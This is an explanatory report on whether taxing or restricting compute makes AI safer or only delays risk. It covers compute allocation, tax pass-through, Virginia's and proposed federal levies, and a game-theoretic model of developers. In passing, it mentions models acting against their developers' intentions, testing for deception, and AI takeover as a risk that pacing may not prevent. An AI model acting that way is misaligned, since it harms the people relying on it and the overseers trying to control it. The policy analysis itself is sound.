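# When taxing compute improves AI safety and when it only slows progress

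## What taxing compute means and what would count as a safety gain

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Engineers measure it in chip time, such as the hours one processor runs, or in arithmetic operations. A compute tax raises its price. Governments can also make compute more expensive or scarcer by limiting chip exports or charging for the electricity that data centers use. These measures may make AI safer if developers respond by devoting a larger share of their effort to preventing harm, or if they build dangerous systems more slowly and someone makes good use of the extra time. The measures may also reduce safety work along with all other AI work, delaying the danger without lessening it.

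A large AI developer uses its compute for capability research, safety research and customer inference. Capability research makes models able to do more, and it includes both long training runs and the smaller experiments that help researchers decide what to train next. Safety research makes models less likely to cause serious harm. Customer inference is running finished models for paying users. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a developer divides its chips among these uses. It starts from the premise that all three compete for the same hardware, so an hour of chip time used for safety research can't also serve customers or advance capability. Gan quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A tax official who counts chips as they leave the factory therefore can't tell which will be used for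 safety research.

Governments take an interest in compute because it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Ideas travel with people and anyone can copy a program, but chips are expensive physical objects kept in large buildings with conspicuous power lines, and very few firms can make the advanced ones. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic, which called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" when it published figures on its own compute in September 2026. Supply is also tight. *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the memory makers SK hynix and Micron had sold out their year's production of the fast memory that AI chips need, and new data centers faced queues of three to seven years for a grid connection.

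Chip buyers are less concentrated than chip makers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably account for less than half. A tax on every AI chip would therefore fall heavily on firms that are not involved in building the most advanced models.

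A compute or chip tax adds a charge when someone buys chips or rents time on them. An export limit bans the sale of advanced chips to buyers in certain countries or requires a license for it. The United States first applied broad limits of this kind to China in October 2022. Buyers who lose their supplier pay more for the chips they can still find, even though the limit itself sets no price. An energy charge raises the cost of running chips. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

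### Taxing an input, an output or the harm itself

The economic case for such measures begins with external costs, which a producer's activity imposes on people who have no say in it and aren't compensated. Suppose a training run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage to others. The expected external cost is ten million dollars, which a developer who considers only its own finances will ignore. A ten-million-dollar tax on that run would make the developer bear that cost. Economists call this a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue that investment in safety lags behind investment in capability because developers keep the rewards from powerful models while society bears the harms.

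Faivre and Cen name two purposes for a tax besides correction: redistributing the costs and gains of AI, and paying for the regulators who oversee it. A compute tax could do both well without changing how dangerous the models are, so the revenue it raises is not evidence of a safety gain.

The effect of a tax depends on what the government taxes. With a power station, it could tax the coal (an input), the electricity (an output) or the measured smoke (the harm). A tax on smoke encourages the owner to cut smoke by the cheapest means, including filters, whereas a tax on coal rewards burning less coal but not installing a filter. For AI, the inputs comparable to coal are chips, chip time and power; the output is the service customers buy; and the harm is the damage from a disaster, or the risk of one. No instrument measures that risk, and a tax charged after a disaster comes too late to change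 anyone's behavior. These problems make an input tax appealing.

The drawback of a tax is that people economize on whatever it covers. Faivre and Cen give the example of data centers, where a tax on electricity encourages a company to use less of it and a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier demand. Neither response makes a model safer, and under a flat tax on chip time, a developer pays as much for an hour spent testing a model for deception as for an hour spent making it more capable.

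In the AI safety literature, a "safety tax" or "alignment tax" is the extra burden of making a system safe, compared with building an equally capable system without that care, rather than a government levy. The pseudonymous markovial, in *Alignment Tax*, includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance in this burden, and warns that the word "tax" can mislead. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute needs. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, defines the tax geometrically, based on how far the direction that represents safety inside a model overlaps with the directions that represent capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) connect the two senses of "tax" in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* by studying how the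 price of compute affects safety when safety is itself expensive. A levy on compute can raise the safety tax, because monitoring and safety experiments also use compute.

### One cut, two effects

How much a developer's work shrinks when compute becomes scarcer depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent. Gan assumes an elasticity of one half between research compute and the pace of capability research, so one percent less compute means about half a percent less progress per month, and halving compute cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar value, 0.45, for the effect of compute on software progress. Both values are modeling assumptions, and under either one, a cut in compute slows research by a considerably smaller percentage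 than the cut itself.

If a developer divides 100 units of compute as in Gan's reference case, 50 go to capability research, 5 to safety research and 45 to customers. Its safety share, the fraction of its compute that goes to safety research, is 5 percent. Suppose a measure then takes away a fifth of the total.

| | Capability | Safety | Customers | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
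| Before the measure | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100 | 5% |
| Uniform 20 percent cut | 40 | 4 | 36 | 80 | 5% |
| Same total, safety spared | 39.5 | 5 | 35.5 | 80 | 6.25% |

If the developer cuts every use of compute by a fifth, the proportions stay the same, and any change in safety is a scale effect, meaning it comes from doing less of everything. If the developer instead protects its 5 units of safety research, capability research and customers together lose one more unit than they would under the even cut. Any change in safety from shifting that unit is a composition effect, because the same total is divided differently. A real tax produces both effects at once, and an observer who sees only the final allocation has to work out which effect caused which change in safety.

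The scale effect could make AI more or less safe. Less capability research means less dangerous models for now, but safety researchers also have a fifth less compute. In Jensen and his co-authors' model, safety rises with the compute developers use for it and may fall as performance rises, so reducing both in proportion can raise or lower safety.

The composition effect can also work against safety. Serving customers brings in revenue and capability research keeps a developer ahead of its rivals, whereas safety research often does neither. A developer under pressure might respond to the same cut by using 45 units for capability research, 33 for customers and 2 for safety research. Safety's share would then be 2.5 percent, half its share before the cut.

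The mix of compute uses can change without any cut in the total. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they use their compute and then move much of it out of capability research. Their hypothetical company starts with 64 percent in capability research, 19 percent serving customers, 4 percent in programs that check for misuse, 4 percent in other research and 7 percent idle. In the blog version of the proposal, the same company ends with 19 percent in capability research, 51 percent serving customers, and 11 percent each in misuse checks and other research. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, but misuse checks and other research each nearly triple, which no across-the-board cut could achieve.

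### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a compute tax "worked" may mean that the safety share went up, that developers did more safety work, that a disaster became less likely, or merely that the same danger will arrive later. One can happen without the others, often in ways that make the tax look more effective than it is.

A developer's safety share can rise even as it does less safety research. Suppose the developer in the table ends up with 4.5 units for safety out of 80. Its safety share has risen from 5 percent to 5.6 percent, and it could truthfully announce the increase, but its safety researchers have lost a tenth of their compute.

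In a growing industry, the absolute amount of safety work can rise without developers giving safety a higher priority. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a developer that holds its safety share at 5 percent doubles its safety compute in that time, but its capability research doubles too. Whether the extra safety work is enough depends on how much safety work the more capable models require. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes this relation as a curve. Some problems need solving only once, while others recur as the technology changes. The paper's example of a recurring problem is computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. If most AI safety problems recur in this way, doubling the safety work may be only just enough, or too little.

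The safety level is how unlikely a disaster is, given everything that all the developers do. It depends on how capable the models are, how much researchers know about controlling them, how carefully companies use them, and how rivals respond to the tax. It can fall even when every developer's safety share rises, if the models become dangerous faster than the research can compensate. If a tax shrinks safety research but reduces dangerous work enough to outweigh that loss, the safety level rises, a real gain that people would miss if they looked only at safety budgets.

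The remaining possibility is that the tax only delays the same risk. Gan distinguishes between step risk and state risk. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, however slowly the developer gets there. State risk builds up while a model of a given capability is in use, since every month brings new chances of misuse or of the model acting against its developers' intentions. At full speed, the developer Gan describes takes 18 months to go from automating its own coding to outperforming the top human experts. Under Gan's formula, a permanent 20 percent cut in research compute stretches this to a little over 19 months. Step risk stays the same, and state risk has about an extra month to accumulate. Only what safety researchers learn in the added time can lower the total risk, and a uniform cut takes away a fifth of their compute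 too.

A compute tax improves safety only if it raises the safety level. Nobody can observe that level directly, so the safety share and the amount of safety work are worth tracking because outsiders can in principle measure them, but they measure the means to safety rather than safety itself. Postponing a disaster has some value of its own, since people live through the intervening months unharmed, though they also wait longer for whatever good the technology would have done. To count the delay as a safety gain, one has to say what will happen in the added time and why that should make a disaster less likely. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and want governments to spend the year setting up something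 more durable.

Safety with and without a tax should also be compared over the whole path to the same level of capability. By that standard, a tax that only changes the dates produces no safety gain. Comparing on a fixed calendar date makes any slowdown look good, because the models of that date are less capable than they would otherwise have been.

### What developers disclose about their safety compute

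Measured figures are scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The company tallied its compute use from July 13 to July 20, 2026, and about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Within the part of that research and development that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12 percent.

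Anthropic describes these as conservative estimates. It did not count work that advances both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous use. It also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute is a poor guide to its share of effort. If safety research relies more on people and less on chips, that favors a compute tax, because the tax would raise the cost of safety research by a smaller percentage than the cost of capability research.

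One week is a short sample, and a big training run that week would have lowered the safety figure. Anthropic's 6 percent is also a share of research compute, which excludes serving customers, whereas Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute. On Anthropic's basis, the figure for Gan's developer would be 5 out of 55, or about 9 percent. Converting Anthropic's figure to a share of all compute requires knowing how much of a company's compute is for research. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research, 6 percent of it would be 4.4 percent of the total.

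No other large developer appears to have published a comparable measurement. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems, but that compute is now a small part of what the company uses. OpenAI's 20 percent overhead for monitoring goes to watching models at work, not to research. The closest match in form is Dean and Larsen's invented company, where 4 of the 68 points of research compute, again about 6 percent, lie outside capabilities. Gan cites a 2024 appeal by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

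Better numbers would need a common method and somebody to check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report their compute by use and that outside auditors verify the reports. Separating safety from capability research is hard because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. Their definition has to hold up when companies rename projects to escape it, and a tax that charged less for safety compute would give every developer a reason to label capability research as safety research.

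## Work out how much the measure raises the price of compute

A developer responds to the price it pays for compute, which may rise by far less than the official tax rate. A tax on chips passes through a chip maker, a server assembler and often a cloud company before it reaches the developer, and any of them may lower its own price to keep a customer. Pass-through is the share of the tax that reaches the developer as a higher price for compute. If pass-through is close to zero, the tax gives the developer little reason to change anything, however high the official rate is.

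### Splitting the tax between seller and buyer

In a competitive market the split depends on the elasticity of supply, which measures how strongly sellers respond to the price they receive, and the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to the price they pay. With both written as positive numbers, the formula is:

buyer's share of the tax = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

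A tax of t percent opens a gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller keeps. If the buyer's price rises by b percent, the seller's falls by t − b percent. The number of chips buyers want then falls by b times the demand elasticity, and the number sellers offer falls by (t − b) times the supply elasticity. The market settles where these two reductions are equal, and solving for b gives the formula. The result is the same whether the buyer or the seller sends the tax to the government, because the gap is the same.

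Take a 20 percent tax on chips, a supply elasticity of 0.25 and a demand elasticity of 1. The buyer's share is 0.25 divided by 1.25, or one fifth, so the buyer's price rises by about 4 percent and the seller absorbs the other 16. (The formula is exact only for very small taxes. If both elasticities stay constant, the precise rise is 3.7 percent.) Both elasticities are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them:

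| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Buyer's share | Buyer's price | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | no change | no change |
| 0.25 | 1 | 20% | +4% | −4% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | +10% | −2.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | +15% | −15% |

When buyers are reluctant to cut back on compute, they bear more of the tax but reduce their purchases less. A large rise in the price of compute therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large fall in its use.

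The top row is close to the situation in a shortage. Factories at full capacity can't make more chips however high the price, and the price is already as high as it can go without leaving some chips unsold. Sellers therefore can't add the tax on top, and it comes out of their profit instead. Because the year's production of AI memory was sold out, a worldwide chip tax in 2026 would mostly have reduced the profits of chip and memory makers. That might be good fiscal policy, but developers would have had about as much compute at about the same price.

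Scarcity protects buyers only temporarily, because lower profits discourage sellers from building new factories. Over several years, supply responds much more strongly, as in the bottom row. Sellers can also escape a national tax by shipping elsewhere. Suppose the taxing country buys half the world's chips, world supply has an elasticity of 0.25, and demand has an elasticity of 1 everywhere. Because sellers can divert chips abroad, the supply elasticity facing the taxing country is (0.25 + 0.5) / 0.5, or 1.5. Its buyers then bear 60 percent of the tax, and a 20 percent tax raises their price by 12 percent instead of 4 percent. A chip maker that keeps its prices below what buyers would pay, and lets them queue, can add the tax to the invoice without losing a sale. The developer then pays more for the same number of chips.

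A seller with high margins can absorb a tax, but doing so may not be the most profitable choice. The formula above assumes competition, and a dominant chip maker sets its price differently. For example, suppose a chip costs $25 to make and sells for $100 before a 20 percent tax. If demand follows a straight line, buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, and the seller profits most by raising the buyer's price to only $102.50, a pass-through of one eighth. If buyers are equally sensitive at every price, the seller profits most by charging them $120, which is full pass-through. So whether a very profitable chip maker will absorb a tax depends on how its customers respond to price.

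Chips are also only part of the cost of compute. If servers and network equipment make up 70 percent of the cost, a 4 percent rise in their price raises the cost of compute by 2.8 percent.

### Why energy charges need very high rates

If the developer bears the whole of an energy tax, the percentage rise in the total cost of compute is electricity's share of that cost multiplied by the tax as a percentage of the electricity price.

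Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the annual cost of a typical American AI data center, based on Epoch AI's model of a facility with one gigawatt of computing equipment. In the model, electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to its power use. The facility therefore uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, at a cost of about $590 million. Its total cost is $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase of servers and buildings spread over their useful lives.

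Electricity's share of the yearly cost depends heavily on how long the servers last. Epoch AI puts that cost at about $13 billion if computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, which would make electricity 4.5 or 8.4 percent of the total. The share is smaller still for a developer that rents its compute, because the rent includes the provider's profit.

When electricity makes up 7 percent of the cost of compute, raising that cost by 10 percent takes an electricity tax of about 144 percent, or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour on top of the 8.34 cents the operator already pays. Axios' *When (any) price is right* (2026) warned that power shortages could push electricity to a larger share of technology companies' costs. If the price of power doubled, the share would rise to 13 percent and the necessary tax rate would fall to 77 percent. But the tax would still have to be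 nearly 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, because it would have to add 10 percent to a total cost that hasn't fallen.

### Electricity taxes in Virginia and Congress

Virginia already taxes the electricity data centers use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026, through the end of June 2028, whether they generate the power themselves or buy it from a utility. For a facility like Epoch AI's, which pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, this adds 13 percent to the electricity bill and about 0.9 percent to the cost of compute. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) gives the rate as $0.11, ten times the enacted rate, which would have raised the cost of compute by about 9 percent.

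The state keeps at most $600 million a year. At the full rate, it collects that much from about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what eight such facilities use. It returns any excess to operators the following year, less administrative costs, in proportion to what they paid. Growth beyond that level of consumption therefore lowers the effective rate for everyone, and at twice that level the rate would be little more than half a cent per kilowatt-hour.

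Lawmakers were thinking about local costs. Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) reported that Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted the industry to pay its "fair share" without driving up costs for Virginia families. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the tax Pigouvian, but the harms it refers to are regional ones caused by data centers, and electricity use is a much better proxy for those than for the danger of a model.

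A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would charge data centers above one megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or about 0.8 percent of the cost of compute. Its sponsor, Andrea Salinas, expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). The bill would divide the money equally among conservation, housing, toxic waste cleanup, highways and energy loan guarantees. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for a tax on data centers' energy use to pay for health care, jobs and education (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

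### Senator Wyden's tax on receipts

Senator Ron Wyden proposes to tax data center operators' gross receipts. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published in August, describes a "low single-digit rate". Draft legislative text followed on October 23, with the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). If the rate were 3 percent and operators passed the full tax on to customers, the rent for compute would rise by about 3 percent.

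A company that runs models on its own chips has no rent to tax, so Google and Meta could avoid the tax while developers that rent compute would pay it. To prevent this, the staff would estimate minimum receipts for the largest players by adding up a data center's yearly expenses, part of the cost of its assets, and a profit markup. The suggested thresholds are $25 billion of data center assets for an operator and $2 billion of yearly spending for a customer. For all but the largest operators, the tax would shrink in proportion to the share of assets that predate 2024.

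The package would also end several tax breaks for new data centers, including the immediate deduction of equipment costs. If an owner had to spread that deduction evenly over five years, the delay would cost it about 3 percent of the equipment's price, assuming the 21 percent federal corporate tax and a discount rate of 8 percent. That is about 2 percent of the cost of compute if equipment is 70 percent of the total. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. They would therefore be affected mainly through the rents that profitable owners charge them.

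Wyden wants the revenue mainly for workers displaced by AI. His staff say the proposals "will not end data center development". A tax meant to raise money works best when the taxed activity hardly shrinks, but that outcome would be a failure for a tax meant to slow dangerous research.

### Chip tariffs and token taxes

The measure with the highest rate barely affects American developers. On January 15, 2026, the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Thomson Reuters, *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority*, 2026). White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* lists exemptions for chips going into American data centers, into research and development in the country, and to startups, so a developer that installs its chips in an American data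 center pays no tariff on them. The stated aim of the exemptions is to build up the domestic technology supply chain.

If the data center exemption ended and buyers bore the whole tariff, the cost of compute would rise by as much as 17.5 percent. This estimate again takes equipment as 70 percent of the total cost and assumes that the tariff would apply to all of it. If buyers bore only one fifth of the tariff, the rise would be 3.5 percent. The president's proclamation required the Commerce Department to review the market for data center chips by July 1, 2026, and JD Supra's *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry* noted that the review could lead to changes in the tariff.

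Token taxes apply to AI companies' sales of tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define a token tax as a surcharge on customer inference at the point of sale. At a 10 percent rate, a company owes ten cents for every dollar of tokens it bills. Their proposal would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Leddy reports that Representative Greg Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, would tie the tax rate to the unemployment rate and spend the revenue on job programs.

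Neither version taxes training runs or research experiments. A token tax could make them slightly cheaper, because when customers buy less inference, the developer can use the freed chips for research. Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax they propose as a low risk to innovation, and a tax on arithmetic operations as a high risk. Someone who wants to slow capability research might well prefer the tax on operations for that reason.

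### Whether a sales tax exemption is a subsidy

While states debate these taxes, 38 to 40 of them give data centers sales tax exemptions or other breaks, by Robinson's count. Texas waives its 6.25 percent state sales tax on servers and electricity for large projects, and Georgia's exemptions cost state and local governments an estimated $2.5 billion in 2026.

Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, argues that generally available exemptions for business inputs make the tax system more neutral. On this view, a sales tax should apply once, to the final purchase. If a company pays it on servers and its customers pay it again on the service, the same value is taxed twice. Ramzanali, by contrast, counts the exemptions among the ways the tax code helps pay for the AI boom.

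The details of the exemptions weaken the neutrality argument. To qualify in Virginia, an operator generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). An exemption with that threshold isn't generally available. And where the finished AI service isn't subject to sales tax, the state taxes neither the inputs nor the service.

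The disagreement is about which baseline to use, and it doesn't change how much repealing the exemption would raise the price of compute. Virginia's exemption costs the state about $1.6 billion a year, by the estimate Robinson cites, and Wingfield reports $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in fiscal year 2025. Together these figures suggest a saving of about 5 percent on equipment, or 3.5 percent of the cost of compute, which is roughly four times what the electricity tax adds. Virginia still makes compute cheaper on balance if the baseline is ordinary sales tax, but 0.9 percent more expensive if the baseline is untaxed inputs.

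Repealing exemptions may therefore raise the price of compute more than the new taxes do. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants to abolish his state's last exemption for new data centers, but he needs the legislature's approval. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio would go much further, with a federal tax equal to 100 percent of any incentive that a state or local government gives a data center (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*).

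Few of these measures are meant to improve AI safety. Ramzanali's reasons for taxing AI include revenue, fairness, costs to communities, layoffs and the concentration of power. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers started choosing among taxes before deciding what a tax should achieve. A measure aimed at jobs or electricity bills might still improve safety, but only through its effect on the price of compute.

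### How the increases compare with the trend

Compute has been getting cheaper on its own. Since 2019, the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5 times a year while their hardware costs have doubled each year, according to Epoch AI figures in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The hardware cost of a given amount of computation has therefore fallen by about 20 percent a year. The table assumes that sellers pass the measure's full cost on to buyers, that equipment makes up 70 percent of the cost of compute, and that the total cost of compute falls at the same rate as the hardware cost.

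| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Rise in the cost of compute | Time for falling prices to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia electricity tax, 1.1 cents per kWh | In force until June 2028 | 0.9% | 2 weeks |
| Salinas electricity tax, 1 cent per kWh | Bill | 0.8% | 2 weeks |
| Wyden receipts tax, if the rate is 3% | Draft | 3% | 7 weeks |
| Repeal of a 6.25% sales tax exemption | Illustration | 4.4% | 10 weeks |
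| 25% chip tariff without the data center exemption | Illustration | 17.5% | 9 months |
| Casar token tax | Bill | None for research | None |

The trend comes from years when chips were easier to get, and a shortage can slow the fall in prices or reverse it. The last column gives the size of the tax as a delay, which is how much later developers reach any given price of compute. A delay of two weeks doesn't mean that the tax stops working after two weeks, because compute remains more expensive than it would otherwise have been for as long as the tax lasts.

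Spending has grown even faster than prices have fallen. A developer that doubles its budget every year makes up for a 4 percent price rise in about three weeks. Wyden's staff put 2026 data center spending by hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) at roughly $700 billion, more than a thousand times what Virginia's tax can raise in a year. An evaluator who only compared compute use before and after any of these taxes would find that it had gone up, so detecting a tax's effect requires estimating how much compute developers would have used in the same year without it.

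### Why long contracts delay the response

Even a tax that eventually reaches developers in full may do little at first. Wyden's staff describe how a hyperscaler may commit, before a data center is built, to lease all of its capacity for many years. If the rent is fixed, the operator bears any new tax until the lease ends, unless the lease lets it pass the tax on to the tenant. Wingfield advises Virginia's data center operators to check their leases and utility agreements for such terms. These charges are easy to calculate in Virginia because the law requires electricity suppliers to list the tax separately on the bill.

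A developer that does pay the tax may still have no reason to use less compute. It owes rent for the chips whether or not it runs them, so switching them off saves only the electricity and the tax on it. Epoch AI's facility costs about $1.20 in total for every kilowatt-hour it uses, and work worth that much is still worth doing when the tax adds 1.1 cents. The tax matters when the developer decides how much capacity to contract for next.

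If contracts last five years and expire evenly, a fifth of the old capacity comes up for renewal each year. The new price spreads faster when capacity is growing rapidly. If total capacity doubles in a year, half of it is new by the end of the year, and about 60 percent of the total, including renewals, could carry the new price. The true figure would be lower, because developers sign contracts for much of the new capacity before a tax begins.

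Virginia's tax lasts two years, so a developer with a five-year lease from early 2026 might not renegotiate until after the tax has expired. To influence developers' decisions, a government would have to announce a lasting tax well before it took effect, while they were still planning the data centers it would cover. That notice would also give them time to stockpile chips before the tax began.

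## Predict how a developer divides dearer compute between capability and safety

When compute becomes more expensive, a developer must decide how much to buy and how to split it between capability research and safety research. Jensen and colleagues model rival developers who make both decisions at once. In their model, a price rise can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on how strongly performance and safety each respond to compute and how much harder it is to make stronger systems safe.

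### The model

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses an amount Xp to improve performance and an amount Xs to improve safety. Customer inference is left out, so the safety share here is a share of research compute. Two formulas turn compute into results:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Performance, p, measures how good the developer's system is. B is the developer's productivity, and β is the percentage by which performance rises when capability compute rises by one percent. With β = 0.5, quadrupling capability compute doubles performance.

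Safety, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 mean nine to one, or a 90 percent chance of no disaster. A measures how easy safety is to produce, and α does for safety what β does for performance. The tradeoff parameter, θ, is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by one percent and safety spending stays the same. At θ = 0, a stronger system is no harder to make safe. If θ is negative, safety rises with performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as an example, since few people will buy one that isn't both capable and safe.

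The developers compete for a prize worth 1. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its own performance divided by everyone's performance added together, so a developer twice as good as its only rival wins two times in three. Nobody collects the prize if there is a disaster. In the basic version each developer can cause one independently, and the chance σ that none of them does is s/(1+s) for each developer, multiplied together. Two developers with odds of 9 give 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. This σ is the safety level. Each developer then tries to maximize its payoff:

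u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

The first term is the expected prize, the last is the compute bill, and d is the developer's own loss if a disaster occurs. The formula omits the losses to everyone else.

Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. They found no formula for it. Their program repeatedly updates each developer's choices in response to the others' latest choices until they all stop changing.

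### When a higher price makes a disaster less likely

Suppose identical developers all multiply both uses of compute by the same factor c. Performance then changes by a factor of c^β. Safety changes by a factor of c^α from the change in safety compute and c^(−θβ) from the change in performance, for a total of c^(α−θβ). A proportional cut (c < 1) therefore reduces safety if α is larger than θβ, but increases it if α is smaller, because the drop in performance then adds more safety than the loss of safety compute removes.

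A higher price makes developers buy less, and the main result follows this logic. With identical developers who all pay the same price, a price rise increases the safety level if and only if θ is greater than α/β. When performance and safety respond equally to compute, the threshold is 1. (The introduction to the paper words the condition the wrong way round. Its formal claim and its figure agree with the derivation here.)

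The scaling argument alone doesn't establish the result, since developers can cut one use more than the other. Jensen and colleagues checked it numerically by solving for the equilibrium at many combinations of parameters. The result held every time, including in a version of the model where only the winner can cause a disaster. They call such claims "robust observations" about the model, not mathematical proofs.

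For identical developers with independent risks, pencil and paper gets most of the way. At the best choice, the last unit of compute in each use must be worth exactly what it costs:

safety: ασ(q + d) / ((1 + s)Xs) = r

capability: βσ[q(1 − q) − θ(q + d)/(1 + s)] / Xp = r

The safety condition counts the extra chance of avoiding a disaster, valued at the prize the developer might win plus the loss it would escape. The capability condition counts the extra chance of winning, minus the harm that better performance does to safety. Dividing one by the other gives the split:

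Xs/Xp = α / (β[(1 + s)q(1 − q)/(q + d) − θ])

With n identical developers, q is 1/n. The price r no longer appears, so a price change can alter the split only by changing s. As s rises, the bracket grows and the ratio falls. In this model, a price rise therefore always lowers the safety share if it makes disaster less likely, and always raises it if it makes disaster more likely.

Developers put a larger share of their compute into safety when they are in more danger, because safety compute reduces risk less when the odds are already good. At odds of 99 to 1 in favor of safety, only a one percent chance of disaster is left to remove, while a better chance of winning is worth just as much as before.

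### Two worked cases

This example has two developers with α = β = 0.5, B = 1 and d = 0, which puts the threshold for θ at 1. The price of compute starts at 0.01. A is about 10.99 in one case and 27.47 in the other, so that both start at s = 9. Compute figures are per developer.

| | θ = 0.5, before | θ = 0.5, after | θ = 1.5, before | θ = 1.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | 0.0100 | 0.0195 | 0.0100 | 0.0211 |
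| Safety compute | 2.03 | 1.12 | 2.03 | 0.89 |
| Capability compute | 9.11 | 4.50 | 7.09 | 3.56 |
| Total | 11.1 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Safety share | 18% | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Safety odds, s | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Chance of disaster | 19% | 21% | 19% | 17% |

With θ = 0.5, raising the price of compute to 1.95 times its original level increases the safety share from 18 to 20 percent, but the chance of disaster also rises. With θ = 1.5, raising the price to 2.11 times its original level cuts the safety share from 22 to 20 percent, and the chance of disaster falls. Because the safety share and the chance of disaster move in the same direction in both cases, an official who judged the tax by the safety share would be wrong about whether it reduced the risk.

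If the developers in the θ = 0.5 case had cut both uses in proportion, s would have fallen to about 7.6, but they shifted the mix toward safety, which raised it to 8. In the other case, a proportional cut would have raised s to about 10.8, but the developers shifted the mix away from safety, which lowered it to 10. In both cases, the composition effect (the change in the mix) partly offsets the scale effect.

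It can't undo all of it, at least where s is at least as large as the number of developers and θ isn't negative. Combining the two conditions with the formula for safety gives the percentage change in s for a one percent rise in price:

(θβ − α) / D, where D = 1 + θβsk/((1 + s)k − θ) + (α − θβ)(s − n)/(1 + s) and k = q(1 − q)/(q + d)

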